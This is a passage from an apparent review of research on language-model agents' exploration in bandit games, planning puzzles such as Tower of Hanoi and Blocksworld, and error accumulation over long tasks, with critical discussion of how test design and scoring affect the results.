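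The summary was clearly not enough by itself, since 3 of 10 runs failed when the researchers left out the repeated reminder to reason. Whether it was necessary is less clear. In a longer test with 40 runs per prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in about five runs with the full list of results and in one run with the summary. That difference could easily be chance, and the median reward was higher with the full list. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give more weight to how often GPT-4 abandoned the best button than to the median reward, because a player who never presses that button again can't discover the mistake. This is reasonable, but the direct evidence that the summary was necessary is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

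### Three failures in Gemma 2

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of such results. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B) on 50-step games in which the models chose between buttons named after colours, with noisy payoffs.

They called the first failure greediness and measured it by action coverage, the share of buttons the model pressed at least once. Over 64 games with ten buttons each, the 2B model tried an average of 40% of the buttons, and the two larger models tried about 65%. Without step-by-step reasoning, each of the three tried about 25%. Coverage stopped growing after about ten steps because the models kept returning to the best button they had found.

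Low coverage is not always a mistake, though. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried only 45% of them, yet the 9B and 27B models finished with less regret than UCB, which must use 20 of its 50 steps to try every button once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short game, and UCB would presumably do better than the models in a longer one.

The second failure, frequency bias, is a tendency to repeat whatever action appears most often in the history. To measure it, the researchers generated short histories of random presses, repeated the last press up to 100 times and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each button. The 2B model favoured the most frequent button 96% of the time, even though another had given higher rewards. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time and mostly made the greedy choice instead.

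The third is the "knowing-doing gap". Schmied and colleagues instructed the 27B model to write down the UCB rule, calculate every button's score and act on the scores. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button with the highest calculated score was the right one, which was the case 87% of the time. Yet the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the greedy choice, meaning the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. (Their introduction gives 64%.)

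The definitions help explain this gap. Once the model has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is also the best overall, so choosing it counts as optimal. A choice can therefore count as greedy only while some button is still untried. An untried button has an infinite score, so the model can identify the right choice with almost no arithmetic. The test largely measures the same failure to try new buttons that action coverage measures, except that here the model has been instructed to follow a rule that requires trying them.

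Schmied and colleagues present their printed example as knowing without doing, but it could equally be a reasoning error. After pressing only two buttons, blue and green, a total of 11 times, the model gave blue an upper confidence bound (UCB) score of 1.17, green 1.47 and every untried button infinity. Both finite scores are too low by the model's own formula, but the infinite scores are correct and are enough to determine the choice. The model then wrote that "green's current UCB is high enough to warrant another try", after wrongly stating that green had the highest score. Its action follows from that false comparison.

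*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with three arms and got a different result. The model's reasoning was correct in only 13.7% of steps, and when it was correct, the model acted on it 41.6% of the time. A random choice among the arms would be right about a third of the time, so the model's main problem was working out the scores, or perhaps writing them in a form the researchers could read.

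### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning over many games, which made the reasoning and actions that led to higher payoffs more likely. Regret fell for both models. The 2B model's coverage rose by 12 percentage points after an initial drop. The share of its choices that repeated the most frequent one in the history fell from 70% to 35% when the history contained up to ten repetitions, but stayed high when there were many more. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised coverage more, from 50% to 70%.

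Schmied and colleagues also say that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but they report its size only for the 27B model, which was not one of the two they trained.

A simpler change, making the models try every button at the start, had the largest effect. It brought the 27B model close to UCB's regret without any training. This is good evidence that the model could use information about the buttons but was weak at collecting it.

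Reinforcement learning can also reduce exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in text-based environments without a task and measured what share of the checkpoints they discovered. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% before training on tasks and 18.8% afterwards. An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks has little reason to explore, which may also be why the bonus for untried buttons worked so well.

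### What the games isolate

A bandit game avoids most of the possible flaws in a test. It has no ambiguous request, broken tool or simulated customer, and regret can be calculated directly from the known odds. But researchers still have to describe the game in words and decide how much the model may write.

The test setup can change the results a lot. When Schmied and colleagues labelled the ten buttons with numbers instead of colours, the 27B model's coverage rose from 65% to almost 90%. In their usual prompt, they also instructed the model to keep its thinking short, and they cut off its output at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Doubling that limit during training brought the 2B model to the level of the trained 9B model. The knowing-doing test allowed 2,048 tokens, so the 256-token limit can't explain the result of that test.

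*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested the effect of labels directly. Its games had three options, and in the main comparison each option always paid the same amount. Regret ran from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst. With random labels such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B scored 0.16 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 0.15, about the same as UCB. Naming the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest" raised Qwen's regret to 0.79 and Gemini's to 0.27. Expecting "Highest" to pay the most is reasonable, but because the payouts were fixed, a player could have checked the other two options in two rounds.

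With neutral labels, both models could explore, at least in a very easy game. A researcher who used only the misleading labels might have concluded that Qwen could not.

### Which failures persist in newer models

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B pass arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, who were right 60% and 50% of the time. The prompt summarised each helper's record and included a reminder that a helper with few attempts might deserve another try. The models still chose greedily in many of the 30 runs per model, settling within a few rounds on one helper, sometimes the worse one, and keeping it for nearly all 50 rounds. GPT-5 explored more than the other two. A limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may have cut short some of GPT-5's reasoning.

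They also tested whether Qwen did better with support for the UCB rule, using a version of the game where the helpers were right 60% and 40% of the time. Without support, Qwen ended up mostly choosing the worse helper in 50% of runs. This fell to 23% when the prompt included the formula, and to zero when a calculator supplied the scores. Qwen could therefore act on the scores but could not reliably calculate them. Schmied and colleagues had concluded that Gemma 2 27B could calculate the scores but did not reliably act on them, so the same greedy behaviour can have different causes in different models.

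Early commitment also appears outside bandits. In one game from *Failing to Explore* (2026), the agent must find the highest point of a hidden landscape by querying one location at a time. Models often found a local peak early and spent most of their remaining queries near it. Simple strategies that explored first and exploited later beat the models in every game tested.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic test, in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a limited budget of experiments on problems such as finding the best recipe for a chemical reaction among 1,728 combinations of ingredients and conditions. The models chose a batch, saw the recorded results and chose again, usually ten times. They stayed closer to the recipes already tested than any statistical method did,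 except one that changes a single component of the best recipe so far.

Akke and colleagues traced this to the list of past results in the prompt. When they removed the list from a version of the agent that could still consult a statistical model of the results, it explored about as much as Thompson sampling, a standard method that explores well. Some of this exploration presumably came from the statistical model. They detected no overall change in the quality of the agents' recipes, so exploring more did not clearly help within such small budgets.

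Agents can gather information poorly without being greedy. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave players four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time, and the others did so 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to identify the 90% button. The best strategy is to keep pressing the button most likely to be the right one, but GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the losses from badly chosen presses by only 3.0 points. Every model chose its presses worse than the human players did.

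None of these 2026 studies repeated the test for frequency bias. The bias was already weak in Gemma 2 27B, so it may mainly be a problem in small models. Akke and colleagues found a related tendency to stay close to whatever is in the prompt, but it does not depend on how often an item appears.

The evidence on the knowing-doing gap is mixed. In the chemistry experiments, 92% of the models' reasoning texts mentioned exploration, but a stronger stated intention to explore was associated with little or no increase in actual exploration. Akke and colleagues argue that the models do act on their intentions but can't tell which recipes would be informative. As evidence, they report that explicitly telling the models to explore changed nothing, while a tool that estimated uncertainty helped somewhat.

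*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of a gap between belief and action in gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to fetch a key and pass through a door in a small maze that it could see in full. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to read the agent's position and whether it held the key, and inferred from its moves which positions it preferred. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move under these inferred beliefs and preferences. Reasoning cut the average loss from 0.47 to 0.27. In three cases they describe, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

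Those three cases are easier to interpret than the averages. The inferred preferences predicted only 45% of the model's moves in new situations after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing, so part of the measured loss may come from a poor estimate of the agent's preferences. Okcu and colleagues caution that their measure does not identify the cause of any particular failure.

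## Planning puzzles posed in different forms

In a planning puzzle, the player knows the rules, the starting position and the goal, and only has to find moves that lead from the start to the goal, whereas in a bandit game the player has to collect missing information. Researchers can enlarge a planning puzzle without changing its rules, check every move with a short program, and pose the same puzzle in another form to see whether the failures remain. In 2025, several teams used these methods in a dispute about four puzzles.

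### Four puzzles and a collapse

The dispute began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple. The researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and compared the first two with counterparts that answer without a long chain of thought. Each model had to return the complete list of moves and could write up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers collected 25 answers per model for each puzzle size. A simulator played through each list and failed it at the first illegal move.

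| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 moves | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line by sliding or jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
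| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is present | 11 trips for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rebuild stacks of blocks in a new order, moving only the top blocks | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks | By 30 blocks, earlier in some settings |

Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes of puzzle size. On small puzzles, the models without extended thinking matched or beat the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Shortly before that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles grew, although they were mostly far below the token limit.

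The number of moves does not predict which puzzle is harder. Claude solved nearly all the five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, but failed the river crossing that takes 11 trips. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few worked examples of larger river crossings, so the models may have seen few in training.

To find the cause of the collapse, they added a solution algorithm to the prompt for two of the puzzles. If the models had only lacked a method, they should have done better, but they collapsed at about the same sizes. This is informative for the Tower of Hanoi, because the algorithm specifies each move to make. The Checker Jumping algorithm tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution, so it is not surprising that adding the algorithm didn't help.

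### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the test. One objection is that the answers were too long to write. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for n disks takes

tokens ≈ 10 × (2^n − 1)

This comes to 2,550 tokens for 8 disks, 10,230 for 10, 40,950 for 12 and 81,910 for 13. A 64,000-token limit therefore rules out 13 or more disks, but the models collapsed at about 8, where the list uses only 4% of the limit.

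An earlier version of the comment assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step. The length would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and models would reach the limit at 6 or 7 disks, close to the observed collapse. Readers pointed out that models don't repeat the list, and Lawsen corrected the estimate. In the revised comment, Lawsen argues instead that models choose to stop early, citing an answer from someone else's replication in which a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

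Shojaee and colleagues reply in their revised paper that the models' lists contained wrong moves near the start, whereas a model that stopped early would leave a correct but incomplete list. With ten disks, the first error typically came within about 100 moves, out of 1,023, or after roughly 1,000 tokens. With eight disks, it came around move 40 or 50 of 255. The researchers also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

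I think this answers the objection about the token limit. It doesn't rule out a weaker version of the objection, that a model works less carefully from the start when it predicts that its answer will be very long. The drop in reasoning before the collapse would fit this weaker version.

Shojaee and colleagues also checked whether randomness in how models choose words had caused the errors. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles with randomness and none without it, so randomness was not the cause. But a model can make occasional errors even without randomness. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that the collapse fits an accumulation of small execution errors, even when shuffled disk labels rule out a memorised solution.

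Lawsen's objection to the river crossings was correct. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for all puzzles with more than three pairs, but a boat that size makes puzzles with six or more pairs impossible to solve. Lawsen adds that models were penalised for recognising that these puzzles were impossible, but gives no example of a model that did so.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and pointed out that their models had already mostly failed at three pairs, with errors as early as the fourth trip. The flaw was real, but it affected only sizes where the models would probably have failed anyway.

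### Answering with a program

Lawsen also changed the form of the answer. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and listing them takes about 330,000 tokens. Lawsen instead asked for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact accuracy rates and says there were too few trials for a firm statistical result.

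Asking models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi tests whether they know the method, which they evidently do, but not whether they can carry it out. The program is a standard textbook example only a few lines long. It moves all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the others back on top. A model can write this program without being able to work out where the seventh disk is after 600 moves.

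The result also fits Shojaee and colleagues' finding that supplying the algorithm in the prompt did not help the models. If the models already knew the method, they would gain nothing from reading it, and their difficulty must lie in producing the moves.

The two sides mainly disagree about which ability the test should measure. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that uses a program to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. That is a fair reason to forbid programs if the test is meant to measure how well a model tracks a long sequence of states. But an agent at work can often run code, and an employer would have no reason to forbid it. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that newer models' accuracy on circuit problems also collapsed as the problems required more steps, but much less so when the models could run code.

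Comparing models with people is also complicated, because people make mistakes on these puzzles too, and few would conclude that those people cannot reason. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* treats the Apple results as very damaging, yet concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks.

### A few moves at a time

If models fail because they expect a long answer, they should do better when each answer is short. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They gave the model the current position, asked for the next few moves, and started the next request from the resulting position. They made ten attempts at each puzzle size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

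This is good evidence against the length of the answer as the main cause, at least for this model. It doesn't separate poor planning from occasional slips, because one wrong answer still ruins the attempt. Breaking up the puzzle may also make it harder, because a model that begins in the middle of a solution has to work out from the position alone which part of the procedure comes next. Eight disks is not a fixed limit for step-by-step methods, since researchers later solved a version with over a million moves by supplying the strategy and requesting one move at a time.

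In another version, two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle. They began to struggle at only four disks. In most attempts they made no illegal moves, but moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated the river crossings using only puzzles with a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat with four seats. This is easier than it sounds because one pair can take another across and come back for the next, finishing in 197 trips. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the safety rule is never broken. The model did worst with four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of trips work.

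They conclude that the original failures depended on impossible puzzles. That is true for six or more pairs, but the three-pair crossing was solvable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-seat boats, which Shojaee and colleagues had used for two and three pairs. Removing impossible puzzles cannot explain better results on solvable ones, so the difference there probably comes from the model.

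### A tool that keeps track of the disks

A model that solves the Tower of Hanoi by writing a list of moves has to keep track of where every disk is. In an agent's usual setting, the environment tracks this instead. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, therefore built a version of the puzzle that the model plays through a tool. The model makes one move at a time, and there are at most three legal moves each time. The software blocks illegal moves and shows the model the new position and all its earlier moves.

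With the tool, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole list at once. If losing track of the disks had caused the collapse, the tool should have delayed it. The models returned to earlier positions and got stuck in loops. With eight disks, about 40% of the time they repeated a continuation they had already tried from the same position. Dong and colleagues found this kind of repetition in office software, where a confusing screen was a plausible cause. In this puzzle, the position was fully visible and the rules were simple.

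Su and colleagues suggest that a model writing the whole list of moves can partly recite solutions from its training data, and that playing move by move prevents this. If so, the original form of the test made these models look better than they were.

But Su and colleagues gave the tool only to the versions without extended thinking. This is a large gap because the dispute was about reasoning models, which did better when the researchers had them write the full list. The researchers also ran each setting only once. So the result shows that access to the position was not enough for two models that choose moves without much deliberation. A reasoning model with the same tool might detect that it is stuck in a loop.

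(Su and colleagues justify stopping at eight disks partly with Lawsen's withdrawn estimate of answer length. This did no harm, because none of their models' answers were cut off.)

### Newer models on the same puzzles

Later models do better. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size on its own, and 91% as part of a system of cooperating agents. These percentages depend on how many large puzzles the set contains, so they don't show the puzzle size at which the model begins to fail.

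Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report that accuracy was high on small puzzles but still fell steeply beyond a certain size, often by more than half. They argue that a model with real algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, so a sudden fall points to pattern matching.

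Their own formula for the chance of success undermines this argument. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, it completes L moves with probability of about p^L, and in the Tower of Hanoi L roughly doubles with each added disk. A player who knows the method and uses no pattern matching would therefore also succeed much less often as disks are added. If this player got 99.9% of moves right, they would solve 97% of puzzles with five disks, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve.

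The paper by Utsho and colleagues also has smaller problems. They define the point of collapse as the puzzle size at which accuracy falls fastest, but any model that gets worse at all has such a point. The checking program they printed for Checker Jumping accepts a jump over a checker of the same colour, which the rules forbid, so the program could accept an illegal solution.

### Renaming the blocks

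A model might solve a familiar puzzle by remembering similar solutions or by relying on the usual meanings of words like "stack". PlanBench, a 2023 test, checks for this by changing the words while keeping the logic the same. Its main puzzle is Blocksworld, another version of the block-stacking puzzle. According to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), the usual set has 600 problems with three to five blocks.

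In the renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking become "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists these names along with 19 other sets. In the original puzzle, a hand can pick up a block only if the block is clear and on the table and the hand is empty. In the renamed one, this becomes a rule about when one can attack an object, with conditions such as "province", "planet" and "harmony". Every solution to the original puzzle, translated word for word, also solves the renamed one. A conventional planning program does equally well on both.

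In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the action and condition names replaced by meaningless strings. It solved 27, 25, 19, 15 and 16 of them, respectively. The small differences between neighbouring levels could be chance, but the overall drop from 67.5% to 40% is large.

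Only the names differed between the problems, so Debnath and colleagues reasonably attribute the whole drop to how well the model could interpret the names. But interpretation can fail in several ways. The extra failures came from both malformed actions and actions that were impossible at that point. A model that misspells a meaningless string fails even if its plan was sound, which is closer to a copying error than a planning error.

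The best evidence on newer models comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems, 45 from each of eight kinds of puzzle, and made a second copy of the set in which they replaced every name with a random string. The models had no tools, and any valid plan counted, however long.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
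|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

The problems were also much larger than PlanBench's, which have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new ones had up to 477 blocks, and GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. These results make it hard to argue that language models cannot plan, or that they can plan only when the words are familiar.

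Renaming does not fully rule out memory, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often recognised the underlying puzzle from its structure. For example, it identified the box-pushing game Sokoban even though every name was a random string. It recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle and never the other four. After renaming, it solved a net seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the recognised puzzles and from 141 to 134 on the others. If recognition had been the main reason for its success, renaming should have hurt it more on the puzzles it didn't recognise.

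Limits of reasoning may not fully explain the remaining drop either. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning for the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Unlike in the Tower of Hanoi dispute, the output limit could have prevented some solutions, though Corrêa and colleagues do not report how many.

It also matters whether the grading accepts any valid plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which always works but can waste many moves. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage there. Lawsen had raised a related complaint about the Apple study. Its original Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution but its simulator accepted any valid one, so a model that followed the prompt was attempting a harder task than the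 one being graded.

### When every constraint has to hold

TravelPlanner, a test from 2024, asks an agent to plan a trip. More than one plan can be correct, but a plan passes only if it meets every constraint, such as the budget and the traveller's other wishes. This all-or-nothing scoring produces low success rates even for agents that meet most of the constraints.

Suppose a plan has eight constraints and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all eight is

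0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

A partial score, the average share of constraints met, would be 90%. The all-or-nothing score is 43%. Both describe the same plans.

The result depends on the strong assumption of independence. If the agent's errors all fall in the same plans, 10% of plans fail every constraint and the other 90% pass. If no plan contains more than one error, 80% of plans fail and 20% pass. A partial score of 90% is therefore compatible with any success rate from 20% to 90%.

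Constraints in travel planning often conflict, so an agent's errors can be spread across different constraints. An agent that picks a cheaper hotel to meet the budget may break the requirement for a private room. If it then fixes the room, it exceeds the budget again. Each plan meets seven of the eight constraints, but the agent still hasn't resolved the conflict that makes planning difficult. Partial scoring would hide this failure. As a traveller, I would also want all-or-nothing scoring, because an itinerary that lacks only a flight home is not much use.

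However, all-or-nothing scoring also magnifies errors in the grader. If each of the eight checks wrongly rejects 2% of correct entries, again independently, about 15% of perfect plans fail. All-or-nothing scoring also doesn't show what went wrong. The simplest remedy is to report both scores and the pass rate for each constraint. Shojaee and colleagues did something similar for the Tower of Hanoi when they recorded the first wrong move. Without that record, they could not have answered the objection about output limits.

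*TripScore* (2025), a later travel test whose experiments include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, combines the two approaches. A plan must pass a format check and then a common-sense check, and also receives a graded reward. The common-sense rate is calculated only from plans that passed the format check. A model that often breaks the format could therefore have a high common-sense rate and still produce few usable plans, so readers need both the format pass rate and the common-sense rate.

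The choice of score can also change how much models seem to have improved. *TravelEval* (2026), which scores travel plans on several separate measures, found that GPT-5 was only marginally better than GPT-4o, and only on some measures. It concludes that newer models alone will not solve complex travel planning. Corrêa and colleagues, who count complete valid plans, found that GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems and GPT-5 solved 205.

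These are different tasks, and agents may have improved faster on formal puzzles than on travel planning. But part of the contrast could come from the scoring. If an agent goes from meeting 90% of constraints to meeting 95%, its partial score rises by five points, while its share of complete plans, with eight independent constraints, rises from 43% to 66%.

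## Long tasks with the plan supplied

A model that plans well can still fail a long task by making one mistake in carrying out the plan. To measure how often this happens, researchers can give the model the complete plan and count the steps it completes before its first error. A model's horizon length is the number of steps it can complete without error at a chosen success rate.

### From accuracy per step to length of task

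Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. The model completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to the success rate s and taking logarithms gives

p^H = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, ln(s) is −0.693. With 99% accuracy per step, ln(p) is −0.01005, so the horizon is 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
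|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When per-step accuracy p is high, the task length H that a model can complete half the time is about 0.693 / (1 − p) steps, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can do tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests of short questions understate progress, since a gain from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on such a test.

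The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that an error does not make later errors more likely, and that the model never repairs an error. The last assumption fails whenever an agent can undo its mistakes, for example by going back from a wrong web page. If an agent with 99% accuracy repairs nine out of ten errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves an unrepaired error, and its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. The other two assumptions also fail, at least for some models.

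### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues built a task that requires almost no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99, and this list contains all the knowledge the model needs. Each turn supplies the next step of the plan, in the form of one or more of these words. The model looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the result. In one example, the first turn gives "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the total is 57. The second gives "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which bring the total to −39.

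The researchers first gave seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models one word per turn and required an immediate answer, without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. Within 15 turns, however, more than half the runs of even the best model, Qwen3-32B, contained an error. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

Part of this drop comes from formatting rules. About a tenth of the samples broke them, and the share was higher for Qwen3-8B. Some models wrote out a whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", where the prompt allowed only the total. Sinha and colleagues count this as an error because they had forbidden written reasoning. That is consistent, but it means the score partly measures how well a model follows instructions.

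The models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up a number or add two numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly fell, and it fell faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The main difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else.

### Errors planted in the history

The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on. This could be because they had more text to read, or because that text contained more of their own mistakes. In an ordinary run, the amount of text and the number of mistakes increase together.

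To separate the effects of earlier errors and text length, Sinha and colleagues wrote the earlier turns themselves, in the usual format, and made a chosen share of the totals wrong. They then measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. All the histories were equally long, so any difference in accuracy between them had to come from the errors. If accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1 even after a flawless history, length also reduced accuracy. They counted a turn as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, so a planted error did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

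Both causes mattered. Accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1 even with a flawless history, and it fell further as the researchers planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect on turn 100 after a flawless history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. One possible reason is that models learn in training to continue the patterns in a text, which helps when the prompt contains good examples but hurts when it contains mistakes.

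Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Alternatively, earlier turns may have influenced the models less because the harness deleted their earlier reasoning. Their reasoning also did not refer back to previous totals, so they presumably added up the words again from the start. An agent at work cannot always start over. If it has changed a customer's booking by mistake, for example, it has to take the mistake into account.

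Prompting Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not stop them from self-conditioning when the history included worked reasoning with planted errors. Instructions to check earlier totals helped Gemma 3 at first but filled its context sooner, and Qwen3 made new arithmetic errors during the checks. Deleting old turns worked better, because the latest total contains everything the model needs for the next step.

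It is less clear how often self-conditioning causes failures in ordinary agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures from three agent tests and found that agents kept repeating earlier mistakes in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). But an agent can also repeat itself because a page does not respond. Albayaydh and colleagues report that coding agents reread files and repeated failed tool calls more often as conversations grew longer, but this could also have another cause. Only an experiment that changes the agent's history can show that earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

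### Two thousand steps in one turn

In another version of the task, the model received all the words at once and had to give only the final total. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

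By the horizon formula, this corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one in about 1,940 for Claude. Their per-step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95% would be almost impossible to tell apart on a test of short questions, yet GPT-5 could handle a list five times as long. These figures are rough because the researchers ran the leading models only 20 to 50 times each.

Sinha and colleagues apply the same argument to the Tower of Hanoi dispute. The models in the Apple study made many correct moves before their first error, so they apparently knew the procedure but failed to carry it out. *A model of errors in transformers* supports this view, because it found that small errors accumulated even when the prompt gave an explicit rule for choosing the disk in every move. The argument is persuasive for puzzles with a known procedure, but a model that has to devise its own plan can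 fail in other ways.

### Mistakes that come earlier in longer problems

In *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025), models have to find the route themselves. Each problem is a list of sentences describing a maze, usually a 40-by-40 grid of rooms with two keys for locked doors. The model has to write out every action needed to reach the goal, including the detours to fetch the keys.

Success fell exponentially as the route grew longer. The fitted success rate dropped to 37% at about 86 steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and at 1.6 steps for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 showed the same kind of decline. A constant error rate per step would produce such a curve, and for Gemini that rate would be about 1.2%.

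However, the position of the errors does not fit a constant error rate. If every step carried the same risk, a mistake at step 5 would be equally likely on a 20-step route and an 80-step route. Ramezanali and colleagues found that it was substantially more likely on the longer one. This cannot be seen in the overall success curve, because different patterns of error within a run can lead to the same share of successful runs. Self-conditioning is not a good explanation, because they looked at the first error in each route, before which every step was correct.

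Ramezanali and colleagues conclude that the expected difficulty of the whole problem affects the model's reasoning from the start. This would fit the idea that models reason less carefully when a problem seems to need a long answer. But the first steps of a long route may also be harder to choose. When the key or the goal is far from an early fork, the model has to look further ahead to pick the right branch.

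The mistakes suggest that planning is at least part of the problem. Llama 4 Maverick rarely invented rooms but often left out necessary actions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes failed to collect a key. To find out how much of the problem comes from planning, researchers could give the models the correct route in advance and see whether the early errors disappear.

Irrelevant facts also make the test harder. On routes of 40 to 60 steps, Gemini's success rate fell from over 70% to about 20% when the researchers added as many irrelevant facts as relevant ones. The grader accepts only the exact reference route, so if the task were simply to reach the goal, it would wrongly fail a route that got there with an unnecessary detour.

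### A million moves without an error

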